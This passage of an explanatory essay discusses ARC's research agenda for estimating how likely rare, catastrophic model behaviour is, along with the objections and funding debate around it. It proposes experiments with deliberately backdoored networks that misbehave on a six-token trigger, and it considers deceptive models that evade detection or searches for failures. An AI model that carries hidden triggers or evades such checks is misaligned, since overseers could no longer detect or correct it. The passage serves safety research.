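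Frontier models also reason over many steps and use outside tools. Choosing a token is a discontinuous operation, and a commenter doubted that a method for a single pass could follow a long chain of reasoning in which the model raises many warning signs and then correctly dismisses them. ARC's side replied that handling a single pass already requires reasoning about high-level concepts, so the extra difficulty is probably modest. Hilton was more cautious when an audience member raised complex, interactive failures. He said a practical method would have to handle repeated sampling and even programs that the model runs, and he agreed that this sounded "scarily ambitious".

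### What experiments could decide

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and small models would be enough to study them. Researchers could train a network to misbehave when six chosen tokens appear at six positions, and train a second network without the trigger. If each token has a probability of 1/100 at its position, the trigger's probability is $10^{-12}$ by simple multiplication, so nobody has to count hits. (They would also need to test inputs with only five of the tokens. If those worked too, the probability would be about 600 times higher.)

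An estimator given no information about the trigger should assign the first network a higher probability. The researchers could then train that network to lower the estimate and feed the network the six tokens. If it still misbehaved, the training would have lowered the estimate without removing the behavior. The researchers could also use these networks to measure how often a detector raises false alarms as the input distribution gets wider, and how much a record of the training process improves an estimator.

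Even if the method succeeds on triggers that researchers planted, it might fail on a model that became deceptive on its own, because planted triggers may be easier to find. This kind of experiment also can't show that a distribution includes a trigger nobody has thought of.

The dispute over simpler methods is mostly about priorities. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who is back as ARC's executive director, calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" on the core difficulties of alignment. Critics and ARC researchers can agree that the full plan will probably fail and still disagree about funding it. Someone who expects deceptive models to defeat every search for examples of failure may accept a small chance of a general solution. Someone who expects most failures to be cruder, or dangerous models to arrive soon, has more reason to improve red-teaming and monitoring first.
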